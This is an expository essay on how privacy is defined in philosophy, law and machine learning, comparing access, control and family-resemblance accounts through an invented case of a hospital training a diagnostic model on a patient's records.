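# What privacy means in philosophy, law and machine learning, and why there is no standard definition

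## The meanings of the word and the case used throughout

Privacy is, roughly, a person's freedom from unwanted observation, intrusion and disclosure, or their claim to that freedom. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study it but don't agree on what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry, the term has no single definition in ordinary language or in philosophical, political or legal discourse. Most uses share only a general idea. For Albers (2026), in *Conceptions of Data Protection and Privacy*, to call something private is to assign it to a person or group as their own concern and to limit other people's access to it. This leaves open which things are someone's own concern, what counts as access, and who sets the limits.

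People disagreed about what privacy means before there were computers. Early debates date from the end of the nineteenth century, when photography and the tabloid press first seemed to threaten privacy, and the concept has broadened since. In *Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age*, the philosopher Moor (1997) traces this change through American law. He starts with protection against intrusion, as in the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The concept later expanded to include freedom from interference with personal choices, as in the 1973 abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* (which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022), and limits on access to information, as in the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may collect, use and pass on.

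In machine learning, where software is built from examples instead of hand-written rules, an engineer who promises that a system preserves privacy has to prove, measure or test something. The engineer therefore has to settle on one answer to what must be true for a person's privacy to be intact. Each such answer is a privacy notion. Two engineers can both keep the promise under different notions and protect people against quite different things.

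### Information, decisions and places

The philosopher Roessler (2007) divides privacy into three kinds, according to what others get access to. Informational privacy concerns what others know about a person. Decisional privacy concerns her private decisions and actions, which others should leave to her. Local privacy concerns her private space. Each can be violated separately in a hospital. A clerk reads a patient's chart without a legitimate reason, a doctor bullies her into an operation she does not want, or a visitor walks in on her behind the curtain.

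Decisional privacy is the least obvious of these kinds to a reader who thinks of privacy as a matter of data. In *Three Dimensions of Privacy*, Roessler (2018) treats it as mainly about decisions over one's own body and sexuality, with abortion as the leading case. Roessler also extends it to the way people live in public, where others owe them a certain reserve and inattention. Local privacy, on the same account, covers solitude, the wish to keep one's body out of other people's sight, and the shelter a household gives to family relationships.

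Medical writers usually divide privacy differently, because patients undress and are examined outside the home. The American Medical Association's *Privacy in Health Care* (2024), an opinion in its code of ethics, lists physical, informational, decisional and associational privacy, which covers a patient's relationships with family and other intimates. Roessler regards her own three dimensions as exhaustive, and the association's list can be made to fit them, though not neatly. The number of kinds matters less than the fact that they overlap. In 2013 it came to light that a physician affiliated with Johns Hopkins University Hospital had secretly videotaped hundreds of his obstetrics and gynaecology patients, a case recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Privacy and Medicine* (2009). The filming violated the patients' physical privacy, and also their informational privacy,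 because it produced recordings that someone could store, copy and pass on.

This report focuses on informational privacy because machine-learning systems take in and give out information. This is also what most people now mean by "privacy", as Moor had already observed in 1997. The other dimensions of privacy are still relevant, because a worry about information can affect a decision about treatment. Patients who doubt that a hospital will keep their data confidential may delay a test or not mention a symptom.

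### Conditions, rights and secrets

Someone exploring a cave alone has privacy in the sense that nobody can see her. Moor calls this natural privacy, since rock and darkness hide her. If a second caver happens along, she loses it, but nobody has wronged her. A consultation with a doctor is private in another sense, because ethical, legal or conventional norms keep other people out. A person who enters without authority breaches the patient's privacy as well as reducing it.

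"Privacy" can refer to a condition, which a person has more or less of, or to a right, which others respect or violate. Menges's *Three Control Views on Privacy* separates the two and discusses only the condition. In one of its examples, a housemate peeps over your shoulder while you write in your diary that you have fallen in love. We can say that you have less privacy as a result without deciding whether the housemate violated your right to it.

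Someone's privacy can also be violated without anyone learning anything new about them. Moor imagines a tax official who calls up a film star's tax return to process it, which is his job, and calls it up again after hours to browse. The second look violates the star's privacy, although the official may learn nothing new from it. Anyone who measures privacy only by how much others learn will miss this case. Moor concludes that privacy attaches to situations and not to pieces of information. That conclusion is contestable, but the example does not depend on it.

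"Private" is also easily confused with "secret" and "intimate". Medical data are the standard example of something private but not secret, since many people in a health system know them. State secrets, conversely, are secret but not private. "Intimate" suggests closeness, vulnerability and often sex, but something intimate can be entirely public, as when John Lennon and Yoko Ono put themselves on display at the Amsterdam Hilton. The legal scholar Cass adds in *Privacy and Legal Rights* that both "privacy" and "secrecy" denote holding something back from public view, but people who say "privacy" imply that holding it back is proper.

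In medical ethics, confidentiality means restricting information to a set of authorised recipients, which may be large. In Moor's description of a computerised hospital, physicians can open medical files that secretaries cannot, but they cannot open most billing records, and only some physicians can read a psychiatric interview. A hospital therefore cannot defend a new use of a patient's file by pointing out that dozens of its staff have already read it.

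### Models, queries and the places where data escape

Training data are the examples from which a computer program works out a pattern. In the hospital setting, each example might pair a patient's findings with a doctor's diagnosis. The result is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, De Cristofaro (2020) writes the model as *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input, usually a list of values such as age or blood pressure, and θ stands for the parameters.

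Training is the search for good parameters θ. In the most common procedure, the program repeatedly picks an example or a small batch, computes the model's answers, measures how far they are from the true ones (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The developers then stop changing the parameters and put the model into use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these periods the training stage and the deployment stage.

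A query is an input that someone sends to the finished model, and the output is what comes back. A model that sorts cases into classes typically returns a probability for each class, such as 0.81 for pneumonia, 0.12 for bronchitis, and 0.07 spread over everything else. With a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the query is a text called a prompt and the output is usually more text. Many users have only query access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters or the training data.

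The parameter values of a model of this kind depend on the records used to train it, so information about those records can escape even though the parameters are not copies of them. NIST warns that people who only interact with the finished model may be able to extract information about the data, even when cryptography has kept the data confidential throughout training.

A person can be harmed or embarrassed well before that stage, and after it. Exposure begins when an organisation collects data or puts data it already holds to a new use. De Cristofaro mentions that the AI company DeepMind used medical records from Britain's National Health Service for purposes beyond direct patient care. Consent can offer little protection at this point. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, found that a ChatGPT user who had opted out of training could still hand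 over a whole conversation for training by giving a single answer a thumbs up. During training, engineers, contractors or a cloud provider may be able to access the machines that hold the data. Once the developers release the model, outsiders can probe it for traces of the training data.

A person's data can leak at the remaining points of exposure even if the service never trains on it. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that prompts, uploaded documents and conversation logs may hold sensitive material about the user or third parties. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that were exposed through public links.

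Finally, a model can deduce private information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model reproduces something from its training data, from inference, where it derives a sensitive attribute from its input. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes how scattered remarks in ordinary conversation, once combined, may reveal things that users did not expect to disclose, and notes that removing names or preventing memorisation cannot fully solve this problem.

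### The hospital and Ana

The following invented case illustrates these distinctions. A hospital holds 10,000 records, each describing one visit: the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the test results and the diagnosis. The records come from 4,000 patients, an average of 2.5 each. The hospital made them to treat these patients. It now trains a diagnostic model on the records, without asking the patients again, and offers the model to other clinics. The clinics can only query the model. A doctor there enters a patient's findings and receives a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities, while the records stay on the hospital's machines.

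Ana is one of the 4,000. She has a rare disease, and three of the records are hers.

Suppose nobody steals the records and no clinic tries anything improper. Whether Ana has lost privacy then depends on what the word means. If a loss requires that someone learn something new about her, then apparently she has not lost any, or not yet, because the clinics see probabilities for their own patients and her name appears nowhere. If privacy means having a say over one's information, she already has a complaint, because the hospital put her records to a new use without involving her in the decision. Philosophers have argued over a very similar situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on medicine discusses whether purely statistical use of health data raises any privacy concern, and reports one answer, that people have an interest in how a dataset that includes them is used even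 if no researcher ever identifies them.

Someone might reply that the customs of medicine permit such a use, since doctors have always learned from one patient how to treat the next. That reply relies on yet another meaning of privacy, which depends on whether the information moved in a way that fits its setting, and people who know medicine well could disagree about whether it did.

An engineer would probably ask how much Ana's data affected the model. Her three records are 0.03 per cent of the 10,000 in the dataset, and their effect on most of what the model does may well be negligible. But few other records, if any, describe her disease, so nearly everything the model contains about it may come from her. Her share of the dataset is therefore a poor guide to her influence on a particular output. A notion of privacy that limits the influence of one person's data, as differential privacy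 does, has to account for patients like Ana, whose influence on some outputs may be much larger than the average patient's.

In a variation of the case, Ana's employer has obtained one of her records and persuades a friend at a clinic to enter it as a query. The model returns her diagnosis with strikingly high confidence, which the employer takes as a sign that the record was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. The employer had already read the diagnosis, but he now also has evidence of where she was treated. That could be trivial, but it would matter much more if the hospital had trained the model only on patients from, say, a psychiatric ward, and the employer's record mentioned only a broken wrist. De Cristofaro notes more generally that when the training data are health records, learning that a person's record was among them can itself reveal something about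 that person's health.

Or suppose that the hospital deletes Ana's three records before training begins and replaces them with records of patients elsewhere who have the same rare disease. A year later she visits one of the clinics about a cough. The doctor enters the findings, and the model ranks the rare disease first. The doctor now has good reason to believe that Ana has a disease she had not meant to mention, although the model was trained without her records. Her relatives are in a similar position if the disease is hereditary. Moor describes a woman who tests positive for a breast cancer gene. Her result could one day count against her children when they apply for insurance or a job, though they have shown no signs of disease and have never taken a test.

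People who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether this is a loss of privacy or only a correct but unrequested diagnosis. They can also disagree about the version in which everything goes as planned. Deleting the three records would address Ana's objection to the training, but it would not help her at the clinic.

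## Privacy as being let alone, as limited access and as control

The oldest modern definition of privacy dates from 1890, when the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis asked in *The Right to Privacy* whether American law already protected people from newspapers that printed gossip about them and photographers who took their picture without permission. They borrowed the right "to be let alone" from Judge Cooley, and many later writers have quoted the phrase as a definition of privacy.

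### Being let alone

Warren and Brandeis argued for a narrower right than the phrase "let alone" suggests. Their evidence came mostly from cases about unpublished writings and works of art. In one, an English court had forbidden a man to publish copies of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, or even a catalogue describing them. The judges relied largely on property, but Warren and Brandeis thought property could not be the real reason. If a man's diary mentions that he and his wife dined apart, the law stops others from publishing that fact as well as his sentence about it, and the fact isn't a literary product. They also rejected contract and breach of trust as the basis, because a stranger with a camera could by then photograph someone who had no dealings with him. They concluded that the courts had been protecting an "inviolate personality".

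They also stated the right more exactly, as a right to decide about disclosure. Under the common law, they wrote, each person ordinarily decides how far to communicate "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to others. They called the protection of this right merely one instance of the more general right to be let alone, which they compared to the right not to be beaten or imprisoned. The phrase "the right to be let alone" therefore covers more than privacy. The legal scholar Austin (2010) warns that it is not a good interpretation of their argument.

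The right they described does not cover matters of public interest, so a newspaper may report that a would-be congressman has a speech impediment but not that a shy private citizen has one. The right ends when the person publishes the facts or consents to their publication. Telling a few people for a restricted purpose does not count as publishing. Neither the truth of what a newspaper prints nor the absence of malice is a defence.

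Being let alone is an inadequate definition of privacy because it counts disturbances that may not reduce privacy and misses invasions that disturb no one. If a man rings your doorbell all night but cannot see in and learns nothing about you, he is not letting you alone, but it is doubtful that he has reduced your privacy. A hidden camera invades your privacy without disturbing you.

### Limited access

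In *Privacy and the Limits of Law* (1980), the legal scholar Ruth Gavison tried to describe privacy as a condition, separately from any right to it. Her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins: "An individual enjoys perfect privacy when he is completely inaccessible to others." Nobody who lives among other people has perfect privacy. They have more or less of it depending on their secrecy (how little others know about them), anonymity (how little attention others pay to them) and solitude (how little physical access others have to them). A loss of any of the three reduces their privacy. Gavison's "anonymity" therefore differs from the anonymity of a dataset, which depends on whether anyone can tie a record to a person.

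On Gavison's account, the man at the door reduces your privacy by giving you a great deal of attention, even though he learns nothing and your secrecy is intact. Someone who disagrees can restrict the definition to what others come to know. *A Cognitive Access Definition of Privacy* (Powers, 1996) defends a deliberately narrow account of this type, meant to pick out the invasions that distinctly involve a loss of privacy. If only cognitive access counts, the man at the door doesn't reduce your privacy, though he presumably wrongs you in some other way.

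The castaway is a harder case because he is alone on an island and completely inaccessible, so his privacy is perfect on Gavison's definition. The lawyer Charles Fried had argued in 1968 that it makes no sense to speak of privacy where there is nobody to exclude. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can reach her but we would hardly say she is enjoying her privacy.

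A defender of limited access can accept the result, because a person can have privacy without benefiting from it, and privacy may be worthless to someone who has far too much. Even Alan Westin, who gave the classic definition of privacy as control, described solitary confinement as "too much" privacy, although a prisoner in a cell has very little control over who sees him.

### Control, and control over what is intimate

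In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Westin defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions "to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent" others receive information about them. Fried defined it as "the control we have over information about ourselves". A claim still exists when everyone ignores it, as a creditor's does when a debtor refuses to pay, but control does not. Fried's definition therefore fits better if privacy is something a person can lose. Most of the later debate is about control in his sense.

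Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, restated the definition and added that privacy involves when others obtain the information and what they use it for. The addition matters for data that an organisation already holds.

Some control theorists emphasize access to the person. In *The Right to Privacy Unveiled*, Rickless (2007) distinguishes several accounts of the right to privacy: Westin and Fried treat it as a right to control information about oneself, others treat it as a right to control access to oneself, and Gavison is among those who treat it as a right to be inaccessible.

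Fried also offered a reason for caring about control. We show that close friends differ from acquaintances by telling them things we would not tell acquaintances, and we could not do this if everyone knew everything about us. In 1992 the philosopher Julie Inness built intimacy into the definition of privacy, which she called "the state of the agent having control over a realm of intimacy". The realm contains a person's decisions about her own intimate actions and about intimate access to herself, including access to intimate information.

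Inness's definition fits a diary in which someone confesses to being in love. It fits less well when an official browses a film star's tax return after hours. Many people keep their income to themselves, but income is not intimate in any ordinary sense. Either the star has lost no privacy, or "intimate" must cover whatever people want to keep private, in which case the definition differs little from one based on control alone.

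The castaway is also a difficult case for control theorists. He has plenty of control if that means only the power to stop others from learning about him. But Westin's "when, how and to what extent" suggests that control includes the power to share information. On that reading the castaway has almost no control, because he cannot tell anyone anything, and this is closer to Fried's verdict.

### The device that nobody uses

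Control and access come apart most clearly when someone could look and doesn't. The example goes back to a footnote by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1975, in which a neighbour has a device that can see through walls. As an argument against the control account it runs like this:

1. To have privacy is to have control over who gets access to your personal information.
2. Once your neighbour owns the device, you no longer control whether he sees you at home.
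3. So you have less privacy from the day he gets it.
4. But he never points it at your house, and until he does you have lost no privacy.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts steps 2 and 4 has to give up step 1. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, makes the same argument with a diary left on a café table. Its owner comes back half an hour later and finds a stranger holding it. She tells him truthfully that she picked it up to keep it safe and has not opened it. He had no control over the diary for that half hour, but his relief suggests that he did not lose the privacy he had feared losing.

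Macnish chose the example with intelligence agencies in mind. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American agency NSA and the British agency GCHQ were collecting internet and phone data in bulk for analysts to search later. The collection alone was a vast invasion of privacy if privacy is control, but if privacy is limited access, the agencies invaded the privacy only of the people whose data an analyst looked at.

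A control theorist can reject step 4, as Inness does with the case of a peeping Tom. A woman sees him coming to her bedroom window and hides under the bed, so he never sees her. On the access account he has only threatened her privacy, but Inness thinks he has obviously violated it, because the woman had to hide in a place that was hers to control. Macnish replies that the man intruded on a private space by looking into the bedroom, whether or not he found anyone there. He has only threatened her privacy with respect to information about her, but a threat can be a serious wrong without being a violation. This seems right about the bedroom, though Macnish must then accept that access to information is not the only kind of access that counts.

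Inness also objected that the access account treats privacy as neutral, when people ordinarily speak of it as valuable. She doubts that Robinson Crusoe would thank the first person he met for relieving him of his privacy. Macnish answers that what a rescuer sees at first glance, such as Crusoe's beard, was never private, and that an access theorist can limit privacy to certain kinds of information just as a control theorist can. Inness further objected that access accounts make shared privacy impossible. When she lets a trusted friend read a personal letter, she says, she brings the friend into her private realm and loses no privacy. Her example also fits Macnish's reading, which is that she loses some privacy and gets intimacy in exchange. He takes this idea from the philosopher James Rachels, who in 1975 described relationships as differing in how much privacy people keep or give up within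 them.

Access theorists still have to explain why people feel so strongly about losing control of their information. In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, Lundgren (2021) observes that critics of control accounts rarely try to. Macnish is an exception and gives two reasons. First, privacy protects other interests, above all security, and losing control of one's information harms these directly. Second, losing control raises the risk that someone will look. Before the stranger explains, the diary's owner would be prudent to act as if the stranger had read it. On this view, an agency that stores everybody's email without reading it may do more harm than a single snooper, even though it has not yet violated anyone's privacy.

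### Telling everything

The philosopher William Parent objected to the control account by arguing that a person can lose privacy without losing control. A man who freely tells a friend everything about himself, however intimate, is in control throughout. If privacy is control, he has lost no privacy, even though his friend now knows everything about him.

A control theorist could reply that the man who confessed to his friend had control before he spoke and has less of it afterwards, since he can't make the friend forget. Lundgren (2020) argues in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* that this reply makes the unused device harder to explain. If less control over who knows things means less privacy, then you lose privacy on the day your neighbour gets his device, even if he never uses it. A control theorist could say instead that people have privacy to the degree that others respect their claim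 to control. That explains the café case, because the stranger respected the owner's claim. But the friend who heard the confession also respected the man's claim, so this view implies that he lost no privacy by telling everything. Lundgren concludes that we should not define privacy as control.

Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, answers by redefining "control". He borrows John Locke's case of a man who stays in a room because he likes the company, unaware that the only door is locked. The man could not have left, but he controls what he does in the sense that he stays because he decided to. Menges calls this source control. Applied to privacy, it means roughly that any information about a person that reaches others does so because she was the right kind of source for it. An unread diary gives nobody any information, so its owner keeps his privacy although he could not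 have stopped the stranger from reading it. Likewise, the neighbour's device does not reduce your privacy while it is idle. If the neighbour switches it on, he becomes the source, and you lose privacy.

Menges accepts the consequence that Parent found absurd, that a man can tell everything about himself and still keep his privacy. Someone who talks under the influence of a truth drug loses privacy, because the drug controls what he says. Someone who tells a friend about his health after thinking it over keeps it. The philosopher Peter Railton also kept his privacy when he spoke about his own depression in a public lecture in 2015 and let others put the text online, assuming that he was fully in control of what he did. Anyone who discloses with that much control keeps his privacy. But people who expose their lives on the internet often don't understand the platform they are using, so Menges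 can say that many of them do lose privacy.

Some readers will find this hard to accept. Suppose that a woman has published every fact about her life, in full control of the disclosure, and a burglar then copies her diaries. He learns nothing that he could not have read online. Anyone who holds that her informational privacy was complete until he broke in must separate privacy almost entirely from what other people know. Menges can reply that she lost secrecy, not privacy, by publishing, and that his opponents must produce a case in which fully controlled disclosure clearly reduces privacy. The burglar example suggests that they can, though it rests on an intuition that Menges may not share.

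In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz (2021) identifies a reading of "control" that avoids both kinds of counterexample, but argues that on this reading the control theory collapses into the access theory. He grants that source control does not collapse in this way, but rejects it on other grounds. Source control and limited access imply the same verdict about the idle device but opposite verdicts about Railton's lecture, so they remain distinct.

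Access could define the condition of privacy while control defines the right to it. Lundgren objects that a right to privacy is a right to whatever privacy is. But the right to a bicycle includes control over who rides it, even though a bicycle is not a kind of control. A right to a condition could work the same way. Tavani (2007), in *Philosophical Theories of Privacy*, defends a mixed theory of this general sort, called restricted access and limited control.

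### Two duties in the language of logic

Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, try to state such differences precisely enough for a program to use. They read Warren and Brandeis as demanding that nobody have access to certain information under any circumstances ("no access"). Westin relaxes this to "no access without permission". This reading overstates Warren and Brandeis's demand, since they held that consent ends the right, but the distinction between the two demands still holds.

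Take *a* to be Ana, *b* a clerk, *c* the hospital, and φ the statement that Ana has her rare disease. K<sub>b</sub>φ means that the clerk knows φ. The diamond ◇ means "it is possible that", so ◇K<sub>b</sub>φ means that the clerk could know it, which is how the paper expresses having access. E<sub>a</sub> means "Ana sees to it that", and O<sub>c→a</sub> means "the hospital owes Ana a duty that". A flat duty of no access would then be

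O<sub>c→a</sub> E<sub>c</sub> ¬◇K<sub>b</sub>φ

In words, the hospital owes it to Ana to make sure that the clerk cannot know. Markovich and colleagues never write down this formula, because all their versions of the right give Ana a say. The central one contains this duty instead:

O<sub>c→a</sub> E<sub>c</sub> ◇E<sub>a</sub> ¬◇K<sub>b</sub>φ

Here the hospital owes Ana a duty to ensure that *she can* shut the clerk out. Suppose the hospital gives her a switch that locks her file, and she leaves the file unlocked. The hospital has met this permission duty, but it would have broken a duty to allow no access at all. If it locks the file itself and gives her no switch, it meets the no-access duty but breaks the permission duty. The paper places the permission duty inside a further duty, which the state owes to Ana, to ensure by law that the hospital has the permission duty towards her.

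Other people must also not prevent Ana from telling whom she likes. The formula printed for this has one negation too many, so it instead forbids others to leave her no choice but to tell, which is a reasonable duty but a different one. Further formulas state that Ana has no duty to disclose φ and that nobody can impose one on her. Another covers people who cannot keep others from learning about them, such as a patient who needs a nurse. The nurse will know, but the patient has the power to forbid her to pass the information on.

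The central formula has a more serious problem. Markovich and colleagues use the same symbol, ◇, for what Ana can do and for what the clerk can find out, and they give it the rules of the standard logic S5, in which anything possibly impossible is impossible. If Ana can shut the clerk out, it is possibly impossible for the clerk to know, so under S5 it is already impossible. A hospital could therefore never give Ana the switch without the file being locked, and the difference between the two duties disappears. Using separate symbols for the two kinds of possibility would probably fix this, and Markovich and colleagues already anticipate changing the logic where it has counterintuitive consequences.

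### Ana under each definition

In the version where the hospital trains its model without asking Ana and nobody misuses it, no one has bothered her, so she has no complaint if privacy literally means being let alone. She keeps the right that Warren and Brandeis actually described when she visits the hospital, because telling a doctor something is not publishing it. But the hospital has not published anything about her either, so it has probably not invaded that right.

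On Gavison's definition, whether Ana lost privacy here depends on whether a person learned more about her. If an engineer opened her records while preparing the data, she lost a little secrecy. If software did all the work, no one learned more about her from the training or the clinics' ordinary queries. The employer who uses the model to find out where she was treated reduces her privacy. So does the doctor who learns of her disease from a model trained without her records, if any gain in what others know about her counts, regardless of how they learned it.

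Ana has the strongest complaint if privacy is control, though Westin's original wording fits her case awkwardly. It covers information that someone communicates to others, and the hospital kept her records on its own machines. Training without her agreement clearly counts against the hospital only under his later addition, which covers the uses others make of information. Her complaint is weaker under source control, because she loses nothing until information about her reaches someone new, as it does when the employer gets his evidence from a source other than her. For Inness, the answer depends on whether the information in the records is intimate. A rare disease may well be, but Ana's age and blood pressure probably are not.

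A consent form might meet the objection about control, though perhaps only formally. Birnhack (2024), in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, defends the control account while admitting that people have little control in practice, especially against companies whose business depends on data. Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, argues that the law should secure meaningful choices, which people have only where institutions and technology make some privacy available. Ana has little meaningful choice if she has to sign the form to get treatment.

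The model resembles the neighbour's device. Suppose a skilled attacker could extract facts about Ana from it, but nobody has tried. On the access account, she has lost no privacy so far. If control means an effective say over who learns what, she lost some privacy when the hospital opened the model to the clinics. On Macnish's view, which lies between these two, her privacy is intact, but the hospital has exposed her to a risk she did not choose, which is itself a harm.

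## Whether privacy is one concept at all

Definitions of privacy as being let alone, as limited access and as control each give strange results in at least one case. Perhaps nobody has found the right definition yet, or perhaps the word covers several different things that no single definition could fit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman distinguished two theses about privacy. The coherence thesis is that most privacy claims have something in common, and the distinctiveness thesis is that they involve values of their own, not just values familiar from other moral and legal disputes. Someone can accept one thesis and reject the other.

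### Rights over people and property

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in her 1975 essay *The Right to Privacy* that the right to privacy is a cluster of rights, each of which also belongs to some other cluster, and that there is no need to ask what these rights have in common. In one of her cases, a man owns a pornographic picture and keeps it in a wall safe because he wants nobody else to see it. His neighbours use an X-ray device to look at it through the safe. They have violated his right to privacy, but Thomson thinks we can explain the wrong without mentioning privacy, because owning a thing includes a right to stop other people from looking at it. She explains eavesdropping in a similar way, as a violation of the right not to be listened to, which is one of a person's rights over herself.

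Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson the same year that he had no general right not to be looked at. He had an interest in not being looked at when he didn't want to be, but a right that broad would be unworkable. Thomson would answer that people waive the right whenever they go out with their faces uncovered. Scanlon preferred to say that conventions define a zone in which people are free from certain kinds of intrusion. A society could draw the zone in many ways, but it matters most that people generally understand and observe some system of limits.

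Suppose the man had only borrowed the picture. The neighbours wrong him just as much, though they have not looked at anything he owns. Thomson could reply that he owns the safe or, if he rents the flat, that tenants have rights too. She can probably always find some right that fits, but the more substitutes she needs, the more plausible it becomes that our interest in privacy explains why we have these rights, rather than the other way round.

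According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon's reply quickly disposed of Thomson's view, but the view has kept some support. In 2001, the philosopher Raymond Geuss agreed with Thomson that the things people group under "privacy" are often valuable and that the reasons they are valuable have little to do with one another.

Thomson's view makes it hard to say what is wrong when the hospital trains its model without asking Ana. The hospital wrote and keeps the records, so they are not obviously her property, and nobody looks at her or listens to her. Thomson also denied that anyone has a right that others not know a given fact, and held that only some ways of finding it out violate a right. Ana would have to complain of something like a breach of confidence, and it is not clear that the hospital has committed one.

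Even if Thomson is right, her conclusion is about the right to privacy, not privacy itself. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy: Essentially Contested, a Family Resemblance Concept, or a Family of Conceptions?*, points out that champagne exists even though American law contains no right to it. He takes Thomson to be writing about law, which is doubtful because her cases concern what people owe each other morally. But his point also holds for moral rights.

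### A family of problems

The legal scholar Daniel Solove keeps the concept of privacy but doesn't think everything it covers shares a common element. He borrowed this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another as members of a family do, through overlapping similarities. Solove thinks definitions of privacy fail because they look for one feature in everything the word covers. A feature broad enough to cover all of it would also cover nearly everything else, and a narrower one would leave out important problems.

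Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, therefore listed activities that cause privacy problems. There are sixteen, in four groups.

| Group | Problems | An example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Surveillance, interrogation | A form asks Ana about things that have no bearing on her treatment |
| Information processing | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | The hospital trains a model on records it made for treatment |
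| Information dissemination | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | A clerk tells Ana's employer her diagnosis |
| Invasion | Intrusion, decisional interference | A doctor bullies Ana into an operation |

Aggregation means combining scattered facts about a person. Exclusion means keeping people ignorant of what happens to their data and giving them no say in it. Distortion means misleading others about what someone is like.

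Ana's complaint about the training fits easily into the taxonomy as secondary use, and probably also as exclusion, whether or not anyone learned something new about her. But that does not mean the hospital must stop. Solove holds that calling an activity a problem leaves open whether the law should step in, because other interests may outweigh the problem.

He chose the sixteen by looking for problems that had gained "a significant degree of social recognition", mostly in law and scholarship. His critics have focused on this test.

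### Whether the family needs a boundary

Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, list cases that scholars now discuss as privacy problems: a police drone peering through an upstairs window, Facebook withholding advertisements for financial services from women and older users, and robots gathering data to make farms more productive. All of these would fit in at a conference on privacy law, but a fake news headline shared by TikTok users would seem out of place, and Angel and Calo think nobody in the field can explain why it differs from the others.

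Angel and Calo fault the test of social recognition, which counts a harm as a privacy harm once the right people call it one. They ask whose recognition counts and how much of it is enough. In the early 1970s the law professor Arthur Miller warned that computers full of personal data could help to manipulate people. Manipulation is missing from Solove's 2006 taxonomy but appears in a list of privacy harms that he published with Danielle Citron in 2022. The 2022 list also includes discrimination, although Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had described biased computer systems in 1996. This history fits Angel and Calo's suspicion, but manipulation may also have been added because the practice Miller predicted had become a business by 2022.

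They also worry that defining privacy too broadly hides conflicts. Finding out whether a hiring algorithm discriminates may require sifting through applicants' personal data. If the discrimination and the sifting both count as privacy problems, the word no longer helps anyone see that reducing one may mean accepting more of the other.

Angel and Calo say they do not want to return to the search for a single definition, but they do propose a test. A privacy problem must involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless as a result.

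Solove (2026) replies in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that the test fails on ordinary cases. Someone who posts an ex-spouse's humiliating secrets online is not observing them, and the two may know equally much about each other. The test would therefore leave out disclosure, which most people regard as a central case. Broadening "observation" to cover everything anyone does with data would include disclosure, but the test would then exclude very little. Solove also notes that the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, who wanted a precise definition too, built his around disclosure, so two attempts to define privacy precisely have drawn its boundary in different places.

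Applying the test to Ana raises the same difficulty. Her relationship with the hospital is unbalanced, and she may well be vulnerable. Whether the training is a privacy problem then depends on whether software observes her when it processes her records. Angel and Calo's three conditions do not settle this, and access theorists face much the same question.

Solove replies that a category can have boundaries even if they are blurred. He quotes Herman Melville's observation that everyone can tell violet from orange in a rainbow, though no one can draw the line where one ends and the other begins. In Solove's account, new problems join the family of privacy problems by analogy, much as judges extend earlier rulings to new cases. Anyone may argue for adding or removing a problem, and there is no higher authority to appeal to. He also argues that changing what we call two conflicting values does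 not resolve the conflict.

Solove also argues that narrow definitions do damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that those whose reports had not yet gone to anyone else could not sue. Solove thinks the judges saw no privacy harm because they looked only for disclosure. He may be right, but the ruling depended on what counts as a concrete injury, and judges with a broader idea of privacy might have decided the same way. He adds that he cannot think of a case in which too broad a concept reduced protection, and that his critics supply none. The limited evidence about consequences supports him.

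The reply works against the three-part test and the demand for a sharp line, but it doesn't settle which resemblances count. A theory of family resemblance has to specify this because any two things are alike in some respect. A fake headline and a faked video of a real person, for example, are both false and both spread online. Solove counts many faked videos as privacy problems because they distort how others see the person or exploit her identity, but he does not claim that every falsehood is a privacy problem. His most general answer is that a problem belongs with the others if comparing them helps to solve it. That may be enough for a legislator choosing among remedies, but an engineer who has promised that a model preserves privacy needs a property she can prove or measure, and a list of sixteen problems doesn't define one. She can use the list to say which problems her method addresses.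 For instance, a method that hides Ana's records from the clinics does nothing about secondary use.

### Why people go on disagreeing

O'Hara has a different objection to Solove. Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance explains how people can agree on what a word covers without being able to define it. People who cannot define "game" nearly always agree on what is a game, and even on which cases are doubtful, such as gladiatorial contests. But Solove began from the complaint that people disagree about privacy, which he had called a concept in disarray. Telling them that the concept has many parts will not make them agree.

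O'Hara also doubts that the disarray is as bad as people say. We argue about whether to tax income or land, and whether taxes redistribute wealth or amount to theft, but nobody concludes from this that we don't know what taxation is.

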